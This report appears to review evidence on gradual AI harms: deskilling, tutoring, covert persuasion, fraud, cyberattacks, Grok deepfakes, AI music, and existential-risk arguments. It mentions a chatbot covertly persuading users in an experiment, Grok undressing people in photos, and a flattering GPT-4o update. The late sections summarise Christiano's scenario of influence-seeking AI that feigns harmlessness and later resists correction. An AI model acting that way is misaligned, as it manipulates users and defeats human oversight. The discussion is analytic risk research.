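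This is a fairly direct reason for caution about the Gallup result, because an association appeared when people made their own choices but no effect appeared when researchers chose for them. But Fang and colleagues randomised the kind of use and let each person choose the amount, so the trial doesn't settle whether heavy use does harm. Other research cited by Li and colleagues found that, over a week, people felt less lonely just after using an AI companion. This momentary relief doesn't show whether the effect over several years would be good or bad, and nobody has run a trial that long.

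### Loss of skill

People who rely on a tool may get worse at working without it. Medicine is a good place to look for this, because doctors repeat the same task many times and hospitals record the results.

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera for growths, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspicious tissue on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021 but still did some examinations without it. They compared 795 unaided examinations from the three months before the tool was introduced with 648 from the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones, according to Zhou's (2025) review of the study, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

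This study was observational, so the AI may not have caused the six-point fall in three months, though the fall would be alarming if it had. The later group of patients included fewer women and more people under sedation, and although the researchers adjusted for measured differences, others may remain. They also did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what doctors find. The average number of adenomas found per examination did not fall significantly, and detection of advanced adenomas hardly changed. This was the only study that *Augmentation or erosion?* found in its search for direct evidence of clinicians losing skill through AI.

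A newer trial points the other way. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more (a polyp is a growth that may or may not be an adenoma).

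| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group performed significantly worse after losing access to the AI than before getting it. Six doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same, much as one might expect from chance. The trial was small, and some of the inexperienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase, so it could have missed a modest decline.

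Both results could be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI in their other examinations, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. A possible mechanism comes from an eye-tracking study, in which doctors' eyes travelled less across the screen when the AI was on. If doctors carry that habit into unaided work, it might fade once they have to search for themselves again. In the formula above, *r* would then be well below 1, and the loss would level off.

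Even a lasting loss might be worth accepting if doctors always had the tool. Zhou cites an analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without. The loss would matter when the software failed or a doctor moved to a hospital without it. The loss could also make AI look better than it is. If the doctors in those trials did worse without AI because they had grown used to it, part of the eight-point gap would reflect that decline.

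### Learning with an AI tutor

Students could lose more than experienced doctors, because they may never acquire the skill. But in two randomised trials, students learned more with an AI tutor.

The larger trial was a randomised one in Sierra Leone, with 1,763 junior secondary students in 48 mathematics classrooms (Google and Fab AI, *Teaching with Gemini*, 2026). The students attended 12 schools, and the country's education ministry supported the work (Ghahramani, *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, 2026). Teachers used a tutoring feature of Gemini, Google's chatbot, in half of their weekly lessons for eight weeks. Maths scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. This figure covers everyone in the chosen classrooms, including students who hardly used the tutor. Google was testing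 its own product, but it had registered its plan in advance.

In Sierra Leone a teacher decided when the class would use the tutor, whereas students working alone might use one to avoid the effort that produces learning. *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) reports a relevant experiment in which 334 university students received a textbook and either no AI tutor, a tutor that became available only after some independent reading, or a tutor with no restrictions. Access to a tutor raised exam scores by 0.23 standard deviations on average. Students with unrestricted access did significantly better than those who had to read first, which is the opposite of what we would expect if easy help crowded out effort.

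These two trials are evidence against the general claim that AI tutoring makes students worse, though they cannot show that it always helps. They also provide little evidence about how effects accumulate in a student, because one measured results after eight weeks of lessons and the other after a period of exam preparation. Neither shows whether a student who does well with a tutor this term could do next year's work without one.

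### Covert persuasion

The most direct test of whether many unnoticed nudges add up concerns political opinion. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second and third used an ordinary chatbot, and the third then had one openly persuasive conversation.

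Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. A single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

This clearly contradicts the idea that small effects accumulate. The experiment involved repeated use of a system that argued in a consistent direction and tailored its arguments to the conversation, yet almost no effect built up. One reason may be that people seldom discuss economic policy with a chatbot. If so, the experiment is a weaker test of repetition, but covert persuasion in ordinary life would be limited for the same reason. Velez and colleagues point out that a chatbot also cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation, so survey experiments that assign people to one probably overstate the danger to democracies.

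The effect of open persuasion also fades. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI moved people's views by 12.9 points immediately after a conversation, but by only 1.9 points when the researchers contacted them again in September 2026. Human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4. If the 21-point effect faded at the same rate, about 3 points would remain, which is still a larger effect than eight weeks of covert argument produced. Daily exposure could still have a cumulative effect, since most of one day's effect could survive until the next. The covert experiment is more informative on this because it measured the combined result of repeated exposure.

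A one-point shift could still decide a close election if a chatbot moved the whole electorate the same way. But the chatbot in the experiment argued against whatever each person already believed, so its effects would largely cancel out across a divided electorate. To have that effect, a company or government would have to keep pushing everyone in one direction without anyone finding out. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the persuasive power measured in studies has not carried over to the real world at all. This is hard to establish because observers might miss covert influence, but he is right that impressive results in a study are weak evidence about what happens outside it. None of this applies directly to fraud, where a single successful deception can be enough to cause harm.

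### What would show that harm accumulates

People change without AI, because they practise, forget, age and quarrel with their friends. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) therefore defines a lasting effect as a difference between two courses of events:

effect = average of (state after this course of AI use − state after a comparison course)

with both courses starting from the same state. Researchers can't observe one person on both courses, so they need groups that are alike at the start, and random assignment is the most reliable way to get them. The comparison does not have to be life without AI. It could be a less agreeable chatbot, or one that asks for the user's own view before offering an answer, and these comparisons are often more useful to a developer deciding what to release.

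Taking a baseline measurement before anyone uses the system shows where each person started and makes small effects easier to detect. By a standard calculation, a study needs about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, but about 13,600 in each to detect one of 0.034. If people's earlier scores predict their later ones well (a correlation of 0.7), adjusting for the baseline roughly halves those numbers.

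To show that harm builds up, a study has to measure people repeatedly and find that the gap between the groups widens with use. A gap that appears in the first week and stays constant is a real effect, but it isn't evidence that a year of use would be worse than a month. Researchers should also test people again after they stop using the system, as Pedersen and colleagues did, to learn whether the effect fades.

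The study must also state in advance what would count as harm. Li and colleagues point out that advice is supposed to change people, so a user who becomes more confident or consults friends less often may be better or worse off. A researcher who decides which changes were bad only after seeing the results can find harm in almost any of them. Falling scores on an unaided test or fewer close friendships would be clearer outcomes than "reliance".

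Such studies are expensive, and following people's conversations for months also creates a privacy risk. Li and colleagues suggest requiring more evidence for a persistent personal adviser than for a tool with one narrow task. The largest developers already have the users and the means to run these studies, since they routinely compare versions of a model on small groups before release. A company with 500 million weekly users could follow 500,000 people for a year if one in a thousand volunteered.

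## How does everyday misuse of AI add up?

Misuse is deliberate, whereas an AI system can make errors or flatter its users without anyone intending harm. Most misuse consists of crimes and abuses that predate AI, such as fraud, hacking and harassment, and AI can make them more common just by making them cheaper to commit.

### When an abuse pays

A criminal who is only after money has a reason to keep trying as long as

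chance of success × gain from a success > cost of an attempt

Suppose a scam works once in 1,000 attempts and brings in $1,000 when it does, or $1 per attempt on average. If each attempt takes $10 of somebody's time, nobody bothers. If AI cuts that cost to 10 cents without making the scam any more convincing, each attempt makes an average profit of 90 cents. A million attempts would then cost $100,000 and take $1 million from 1,000 people.

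Cheap attempts also put poorer people at risk. If an attempt costs $10 and has a one in 1,000 chance of success, only targets who could lose more than $10,000 are worth pursuing. If it costs 10 cents, that threshold falls to $100.

AI does not make every part of a crime easier. A thief still has to move the stolen money and risks going to prison. Some criminals' labour may also have been cheap already. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which counts internet crime reported by the public, attributes cryptocurrency investment scams largely to criminal groups in Southeast Asia that force trafficked people to do the work. Software saves such a group less than it would save a business that pays wages.

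### Cyberattacks

In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that AI-assisted attacks had risen noticeably since September. Attackers had used autonomous security-testing tools to break into organisations and disrupt their work. According to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, the centre found that the attackers were exploiting old weaknesses, but much faster. Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* (2026) adds that they could also sustain attacks for longer at low cost by using open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The formula predicts this pattern when only the cost of an attempt changes.

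Companies in Japan must report leaks of personal data within three to five days of discovering them. The country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October 2026, compared with fewer than 200 a month from April to June, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble*. Sada El-Balad's *تصاعد في الهجمات السيبرانية يطال بيانات شخصية لنحو 260 مليون شخص* (2026) gives 163 reports for May and 303 for September. That is about 5 a day in May, 10 a day in September and 52 a day in early October, so most of the increase came after September.

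Nobody has measured how much of the jump is due to AI. The Straits Times' *Millions of personal records in Japan, South Korea exposed* quotes Harumichi Yuasa of Meiji University, who says recent incidents "appear to involve" advanced AI that scans for weaknesses, but this is his inference. Reports can also rise faster than attacks, because one break-in at a cloud provider can expose many of its customers, each of which may have to report it.

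A separate count shows a much smaller rise. *Surging Cyberattacks Target Data of Smaller Japanese Companies* (2026) reports that MM Research Institute, a Tokyo market research firm, found 454 leaks from cyberattacks between January and September 2026, up 49% on the year before. By 13 October the total was 485, which works out to 2.4 leaks a day in October, compared with 1.7 a day over the previous nine months. The institute's count may lag behind the regulator's, but so far only one set of preliminary statistics shows the fivefold jump since September.

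The institute's figures partly fit the prediction that attackers will go after smaller targets as attacks get cheaper. Leaks at firms with 300 or fewer employees nearly doubled, while those at firms with more than 1,000 rose by 33%. But leaks at medium-sized firms rose by only 25%, and small firms may also have suffered more because attackers use them to get into their larger customers.

### Fraud and impersonation

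Americans reported losing $20.9 billion to internet crime in 2025, 26% more than in 2024. The FBI labelled 22,364 of about a million complaints "AI related", and these accounted for $893 million, or about 4% of the losses.

The label means only that the complaint refers to AI, so it misses victims who never realised they were talking to a machine. It could also include somebody who lost money in a fake fund that claimed to trade with AI, even if the fraudsters used none. The true figure could therefore be higher or lower than 4%.

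| Type of crime | All reported losses, 2025 | Losses in complaints that refer to AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Investment fraud | $8,649 million | $632 million |
| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30 million |
| Tech and customer support fraud | $2,135 million | $19 million |
| Romance and confidence fraud | $929 million | $19 million |

In business email compromise, a criminal takes over or imitates a company's email account to redirect a payment. Investment fraud makes up 71% of the losses victims reported from AI-related fraud. Distress scams, including the familiar ones that clone a relative's voice, make up less than 1%, a little over $5 million.

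The FBI compares the $632 million with the more than $8 billion lost to investment fraud overall and concludes that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. That may be true, but we would see the same gap if most of these fraudsters did not use AI. The uncertainty is very large, because if AI played some part in every investment fraud, it would be involved in about 43% of all reported losses, ten times the labelled share. Even then, many of those frauds might have succeeded without it.

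These figures can't show growth in AI fraud either, because the FBI did not label complaints as AI-related in 2023 or 2024. Total losses rose by about $4.3 billion in 2025. Even if every dollar lost in the labelled complaints were a new loss caused by AI, those losses would account for only about a fifth of the rise. Cheap AI may well be increasing fraud, but the official figures are not yet enough to establish by how much.

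### The Grok images

Sexual deepfakes are realistic fake images that show a real person naked or in a sexual situation. The people who make them often want to humiliate someone or amuse themselves, so there may be no financial gain to put into the formula. The effort required still matters, because someone who would never have spent an evening learning to edit photographs may be willing to type a one-sentence prompt.

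Around the start of 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X, used it to undress people, including children, in photographs without their consent. Researchers cited by Bloomberg estimated that users were making up to 6,700 such images an hour, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) reports. At that rate, users would have made about 160,000 images in a full day. The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts from the week after Christmas and found that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", 81% of whom appeared to be women, according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* (2026). Minimal attire includes swimwear, so the 53% does not measure how many images were abusive or illegal.

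Ordinary users did this on a huge scale because one company had made it easy. Taylor Wessing says that Grok's image tool, unlike competitors such as OpenAI's Sora, appeared to have no safeguards against making intimate images, and that the surge reportedly followed the launch of a "spicy mode". A company that controls such a tool can also block these requests, making any attempt much less likely to succeed.

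Regulators moved quickly at first. Ofcom (2026), Britain's online safety regulator, opened a formal investigation on 12 January, a week after first contacting X. By 15 January, X said it had introduced measures to stop the Grok account from making intimate images of people. The European Commission ordered X to keep its internal records on Grok until the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*.

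Nine months later, the British case had led to no finding or fine. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), updated on 14 October, says the regulator has narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content to finish sooner. Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases a court could order internet providers to block the site.

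The law may also leave gaps. Britain's government planned to ban apps that create fake nudes, but the MP Chi Onwurah said it was "unclear" whether the ban would cover multi-purpose tools like Grok, according to *UK steps up action on AI deepfakes as Ofcom probes X*. In September Ofcom told platforms they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of intimate images and deepfakes. Such measures can limit how many people see an image, but only after someone has made it.

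### AI music on Deezer

Misuse can also fill a market with things that hardly anyone wants. The French music streaming service Deezer has published unusually regular figures on this. The table draws on Music Business Worldwide's *Nearly a third of all tracks uploaded to Deezer* and its later *75,000 AI-generated tracks now flood Deezer daily*, a release by Deezer (2025), and Clubic's *Marre de la musique générée par IA ?* (2026).

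| Date | Fully AI-generated tracks a day | Share of daily uploads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 2025 | over 30,000 | 28% |
| November 2025 | over 50,000 | over 34% |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% |
| April 2026 | nearly 75,000 | over 44% |
| October 2026 | nearly 90,000 | over half on the busiest days |

Uploads doubled in the first four months and rose by half in the next nine, so their percentage growth has slowed.

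Some people commit fraud by generating songs with AI, arranging fake plays and collecting royalties that would otherwise go to other musicians. Making a song with AI is itself legal and often harmless. AI tracks receive 1% to 3% of Deezer's streams, and in 2025 up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent. If that proportion still holds, genuine plays of AI tracks make up between 0.15% and 0.45% of all streams. Deezer excludes fraudulent plays when it calculates royalties, so the fraudsters gain little there and musicians lose much less than the upload figures suggest.

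Yet people kept uploading AI-generated tracks. One likely reason is that a track costs almost nothing to make and can earn money on other services, so one company's filter doesn't make the business unprofitable. Some listeners presumably like the songs. Reuters' *Deezer to launch AI music filter as survey finds user demand* reports that Deezer looked at more than 53,000 subscribers who joined from other services in October and found that 57% already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their library.

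All these figures come from a company that promotes itself as a leader in detecting AI music. Its researchers have acknowledged that its detection tool recognises only songs made with certain generators, according to Michigan Public (2025), so the true number of AI uploads may be higher.

### Can defenders keep up?

Defenders can make an abuse unprofitable by raising its cost, lowering its chance of success or reducing the gain. In the scam example, when an attempt cost $10, a success rate below one in 100 was enough to make the scam unprofitable. At 10 cents an attempt, defenders would have to cut the rate from one in 1,000 to below one in 10,000. When the cost falls a hundredfold, the success rate has to be a hundred times lower to deter the same criminal.

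There is some hope, because many organisations have neglected easy improvements. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* (2026) cites the NCSC's annual report, which found that 88% of incidents at large organisations began through just four routes. Fixing a known weakness stops fast attackers as well as slow ones. Enrolment in the NCSC's early-warning service rose by 52% in a year, and certifications under its basic security scheme by almost 20%, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*.

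Defenders also use AI. TechUK says that a British pilot project used it to find hundreds of potential flaws in government code. According to Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*, AI helped uncover two critical flaws in a programming language vital to 70% of the world's websites shortly before the NCSC published its report, and governments and companies worked on urgent updates. Finding a flaw first helps defenders only at organisations that install the update. A small firm without technical staff may gain nothing and then face attackers who have read about the flaw.

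AI developers can also ban attackers' accounts. Anthropic reported on 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). A ban hinders an attacker, though less so now that cheap open models can do the same work and have no accounts to close.

At first sight, British figures suggest that defence is winning:

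| NCSC figures | Year to August 2025 | Year to August 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reports received | 1,727 | 1,831 |
| Incidents that needed its support | 429 | 337 |
| Nationally significant incidents | 204 | 80 |

The earlier figures come from Infosecurity Magazine's *UK* (2025) and the later ones from ITPro. The fall from 204 to 80 is hard to believe. In April 2026 the centre's chief executive said it was still handling four nationally significant incidents a week, a rate that had held fairly steady since October, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026). At that rate, the centre would reach 80 incidents in 20 weeks. It may have changed how it counts them. The second year also ended just before the rise in AI-assisted attacks that the centre reported in November.

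The evidence doesn't show steady growth across all kinds of everyday misuse. Uploads of AI music rose steadily while genuine listening to it stayed very low, Japanese breach reports jumped within weeks, and nobody has reliable data on the trend in AI fraud. The harm depends on how many attempts succeed, while the number of attempts reflects how much money and effort they take.

### Victims and wider trust

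AI misuse directly harms people who lose their savings to a scam or find fake nudes of themselves online. It may also harm people who are never targeted, if they become less willing to believe genuine messages, photographs or voices. Someone might ignore a real call from a relative in trouble, and a politician caught on a real recording could dismiss it as a fake.

Some of this distrust is useful. A person who hangs up on a strange caller and calls her daughter back on a known number spends a minute and may save thousands of dollars. The harm comes from the time these checks take and from distrust of real things as well as fake ones.

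These costs could be larger than the direct losses. If 200 million American adults each spent one extra minute a week checking whether messages were genuine, they would spend about 173 million hours a year on it. At $20 an hour, that time would be worth about $3.5 billion, roughly four times the losses in the FBI's AI-related complaints. The extra minute is an assumption rather than a measurement, so the calculation shows only that a small change in everyone's behaviour could matter.

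The evidence for direct harm is incomplete, but it includes real complaints and images. The evidence for lost trust is much weaker. In a survey of 9,000 people that Deezer commissioned from the polling company Ipsos, 97% could not tell two AI songs from a human one, and 80% wanted clear labels on fully AI-generated music, according to Clubic. People who want labels may still trust the music they hear, and 74% of the streaming users surveyed believed they had no fully AI-generated songs in their playlists. The survey did not test whether fakes had made people doubt anything genuine.

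A better test would show a series of fakes to a randomly chosen group, then ask everyone to judge a mixture of real and fake items. If that group rejected more fake items than the others did but accepted as many real ones, they would have learned to be careful. If they rejected more of both, the fakes would have damaged their trust in real items.

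## Could gradual harms lead to a catastrophe?

Wrong diagnoses, fraud and lost skills could do enormous damage, but they would threaten civilisation only if they combined into something from which people could not recover. Researchers call that an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of what humanity could have achieved. An irreversible collapse or a permanent worldwide dictatorship would count.

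Writers on gradual risk describe two main routes to catastrophe. In the first, many harms weaken society until it collapses under a shock it would once have survived. In the second, companies, governments and cultures stop needing people and gradually stop serving them. This could happen without a collapse, even during an economic boom. Nobody has seen either process run to its end, so both arguments combine steps researchers have measured with steps they can only imagine.

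### A shock that society can no longer absorb

Kasirzadeh describes the route through collapse in her accumulative hypothesis. She uses systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex system affect one another, to trace a disruption through four stages. The examples in the table are hers.

| Stage | Example | State of the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perturbation | A bug in one AI model causes failures in software that depends on it | Strong, since AI errors and misuse already harm people |
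| Spread | A trading error sets off automated trades elsewhere, or one power station's failure spreads through a grid | Good for markets and grids, thin for AI harms that cross from one part of society to another |
| Amplification | One AI system builds on another's wrong output and makes the error larger | Good for networks of machines, mostly conjecture for whole societies |
| Threshold | A glass under rising pressure suddenly shatters | Good for some physical systems, but nobody has located such a point for a society |

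The standard takeover story involves one superintelligent system that affects almost everything at once. Kasirzadeh instead describes many ordinary systems that each disrupt a few parts of the economy, politics or the military, and whose effects then interact. For example, a government that uses AI to watch its citizens may provoke resistance and respond with more surveillance, weakening democratic institutions each time the cycle repeats. As such problems accumulate, society also becomes less able to correct itself, so the next disruption is more likely to do lasting damage.

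She compares this to climate change, in which each emission is trivial but the total is not. The comparison explains the structure of her argument well, but nobody has a measure of how much strain a society has accumulated or how much more it could take. Climate scientists, by contrast, can measure the carbon dioxide in the air and use physics to estimate the warming it will cause.

### The "perfect storm" of 2040

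Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a thought experiment she calls the perfect storm MISTER. MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity threats, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation and rights infringement.

In her imagined 2040, AI assistants and internet-connected devices run homes and cities. Convincing fakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into household devices and link them into networks that attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier germs. Mass surveillance has spread from dictatorships to democracies, and people censor themselves because someone might be watching. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc.

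Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Billions of people lose electricity, financial markets crash and riots break out. Years of fabricated news have divided people so badly that governments struggle to restore order. Small faults in AI systems grow worse in the turmoil and disrupt hospitals and communications. Countries are too busy with their own crises to help one another, and regional conflicts turn into larger wars.

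The story is useful because it shows how one kind of harm could make another worse. Distrust that was merely unpleasant before the blackout slows the recovery after it. But the story supports the hypothesis less than it seems to, because the hypothesis is that a modest shock could destroy a weakened society, and a simultaneous attack on the power grids of three continents would be a disaster even for a healthy one. Kasirzadeh also assumes mass unemployment and extreme inequality from the start, without showing how today's harms would lead to them.

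### Could people rebuild?

Many civilisations have collapsed, but no collapse has ended humanity or stopped later societies from flourishing. Kasirzadeh considers this objection to the idea that gradual harms could lead to a catastrophe, and replies that the modern world is much more interconnected than any earlier civilisation. The fall of the western Roman Empire did little harm to China, but a failure in one region can now reach every other within weeks. Her example is COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains around the world.

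The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread quickly, but poor evidence that the damage would be permanent, because societies recovered and international connections helped them develop and distribute vaccines. Interconnection does make a collapse more likely to be global, which would remove the outside help that earlier societies could sometimes count on. But the perfect storm scenario does not explain why the survivors could never rebuild, and it would need to do so to show that the damage would be permanent.

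Kasirzadeh also considers the objection that the hypothesis would have little practical use because nobody could track so many small disruptions or predict their combined effect. She answers that the world is this complicated, and that a model that reflects this can guide monitoring of how harms compound and when they approach a critical threshold. She proposes a network of bodies that would watch particular sectors and share their findings, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. This is a sensible response to uncertainty, but she leaves it to other work to determine where the thresholds lie. Until they are known, these bodies could report that things were getting worse without knowing whether collapse was years or centuries away.

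### Making other dangers worse

Gradual harm could contribute to a catastrophe even if it couldn't cause one alone. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) argue that AI is already an existential risk factor, meaning something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely or people less able to respond to one. The usual example is a war between great powers, which might not threaten humanity's survival by itself but could lead the countries involved to use nuclear or biological weapons.

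Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen wrote before ChatGPT existed, and their evidence comes mainly from social media feeds, facial recognition and military rivalry. They trace several paths from these to dangers that researchers had already identified:

- An AI arms race could raise tension between nuclear powers and divert money and attention from other threats.
- Feeds that promote misleading posts could make people less willing to accept vaccines in a pandemic or to agree on climate policy.
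- Developers in a race might skimp on safety and carry that habit into the building of much more capable AI.
- Surveillance could help a repressive government to hold power indefinitely.

AI has to do much less in this argument than in Kasirzadeh's. A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic would do most of the damage, and AI would only have to make it more likely. If some disaster has a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people alive, and AI makes it a tenth more likely, the extra 0.1 percentage points amount to 8 million expected deaths. The figure of a tenth is made up. Misinformation did circulate widely during the COVID-19 pandemic, but Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen do not estimate how much AI adds to any of these risks. They also set aside ways AI could reduce them, such as by helping to design vaccines, so it is uncertain whether AI raises or lowers the risks overall.

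In *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025), Adam Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, defends three claims: AI will cause several distinct harms, these will interact so that their combined effect is much worse than the sum of the separate harms, and that effect will be large enough to cause or amount to an existential catastrophe. He starts from a fairly ordinary future, in which no single actor dominates the world, change is slow enough for people to follow, and nobody builds an insatiable machine like the paperclip maximiser.

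His argument centers on how harms interact, with some weakening society's ability to deal with others. Unemployment and inequality can leave many ambitious people without a route into the elite, and they may try to overthrow it with the support of others who have lost out. Repeated emergencies use up money and staff, much as COVID-19 left British hospitals with little spare capacity. Rich people who can pay for private hospitals and gated communities have less reason to fix the problems other people face. Disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on what the problem is.

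Parts of this have historical support, especially the link between inequality and unrest. The link through disinformation has weaker support. Bales acknowledges that disinformation campaigns have probably had little effect on election results so far, and Velez and colleagues found in an experiment that eight weeks of covert argument by a chatbot barely changed people's political views.

His paths to catastrophe include a dictatorship or monopoly too strong to dislodge, and a society that has delegated so many decisions to AI that nobody can control its direction. A polycrisis could also make a sudden takeover easier. A society in chaos might be less able than one with working institutions to notice and stop an AI system that was gathering power, and it might already have given its AI systems much of the power they would need. So even someone who worries only about takeover has a reason to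 care about gradual harms, because they could affect the condition society will be in when a dangerous system appears.

Bales calls the last step speculative, and he deliberately concentrates on what could go wrong. He briefly mentions that harms could also offset one another, as when a dramatic accident leads to careful regulation that prevents other damage. He compares his method to NASA's study of how a mission might fail, which identifies failures worth guarding against without showing that any of them will happen. Three claims can each be worth taking seriously even if they are unlikely to all be true. If each had a 30% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all three are true would be 2.7%. That would be alarming for an existential catastrophe, but it is far from a forecast that one will occur.

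### When society stops needing people

The other route begins with goals that are easy to measure. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), argues that machine learning makes it much easier to pursue such goals than the ones people really care about. An AI system can learn by trial and error to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, because the result is easy to check. Helping Bob work out whether he should vote for Alice is much harder to learn this way, because no quick test shows whether he chose well.

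The health-care software that predicted costs instead of needs had a small version of this problem, as did OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update. Christiano imagines the same problem across a whole society. Police forces use AI to reduce recorded crime and complaints, and eventually hiding failures and intimidating people who complain become the most effective ways to do it. Companies make more profit by manipulating customers. Legislators pass laws that appear to solve problems, while it becomes harder to tell whether the problems remain.

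In Christiano's story, people at first notice when a measure fails and choose a better one, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its flattering model. Eventually this stops working, because the system becomes too complicated for people to correct without more AI, which also pursues something measurable. People keep getting richer for some time, so even experts disagree about whether anything is wrong. Christiano calls this scenario "going out with a whimper". Researchers have documented many cases in which a measure stopped tracking the goal behind it, but the claim that people will lose the ability to correct such measures is a prediction.

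Christiano also describes a more violent ending. Training might produce some AI systems that seek influence for its own sake. While weak, these systems would do best by being useful and appearing harmless. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack could then cause a few automated systems to fail, and the disruption could push others into conditions they weren't trained for. At that point, the influence-seeking systems would no longer gain anything by cooperating. Christiano wrote that he did not know how often training would produce such systems. The gradual decline he describes does not depend on them, but it would leave society far more exposed to them.

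In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he gave two reasons why people might be unable to take back power they had handed over. They would have no alternative to the AI systems that did most of the work, and those systems would be strong enough to stop them.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the argument without assuming that AI systems seek power. People influence society partly by deliberate acts such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because society cannot run without them. An employer has to offer wages that people will accept, and a government has to keep its soldiers and officials reasonably loyal. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

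Their first example is the economy. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and payments to workers have stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century. Coffee shops serve coffee because customers have money, and most customers have money because somebody needs their work. If AI did the work better and more cheaply, firms that kept people in charge would lose business to firms that did not. Young people would have less reason to learn skills that AI would soon have, which would speed up the change.

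In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people live comfortably on investments or state payments but direct an ever smaller share of economic activity. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Owning shares might not protect them for long. England's landed aristocrats began the industrial revolution with most of the country's wealth but lost power to entrepreneurs.

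The steady share of income going to workers suggests that this process had hardly begun when Kulveit and colleagues wrote their paper, but it offers limited reassurance. In their simplified model, based on work by Korinek and Suh, wages rise early in automation and then collapse before machines can do everything, so rising pay would not show that workers were safe. The main counterargument is that automation has repeatedly created new jobs and raised the value of the remaining tasks. Whether it will do so again depends on whether people keep an advantage at something others will pay for.

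In culture, a recipe or a way of settling disputes tends to spread if it helps the people who use it, and a belief that destroys its followers tends to die out with them. If AI systems also create and pass on ideas, a destructive ideology could keep spreading without many human followers. An early example from Kulveit and colleagues is Sydney, the moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with Sydney, the conversations entered the training data of later models, and other companies' models could then imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting.

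That case did little harm, and the evidence for a wider cultural takeover is thin. AI-generated songs make up a large share of uploads to Deezer but have drawn little of the audience. Kulveit and colleagues think, though, that human culture can lose influence without declining. They point to Indigenous peoples in North America, many of whom now use modern technology to produce and share more art than ever, while their cultures remain marginal in the countries where they live.

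Governments depend on people for taxes, for soldiers and police, and for officials who apply the law. This dependence gives the public some leverage, since workers can refuse to cooperate and troops can refuse to fire on a crowd. AI could supply much of the revenue and do much of the work of soldiers and police. States that live on oil revenue offer the best evidence of what might follow. Their rulers need less from taxpayers, so they can often ignore the public and buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. This outcome isn't inevitable, as Norway has remained a democracy despite its oil wealth, but it had strong institutions before it found oil and still taxes its citizens heavily.

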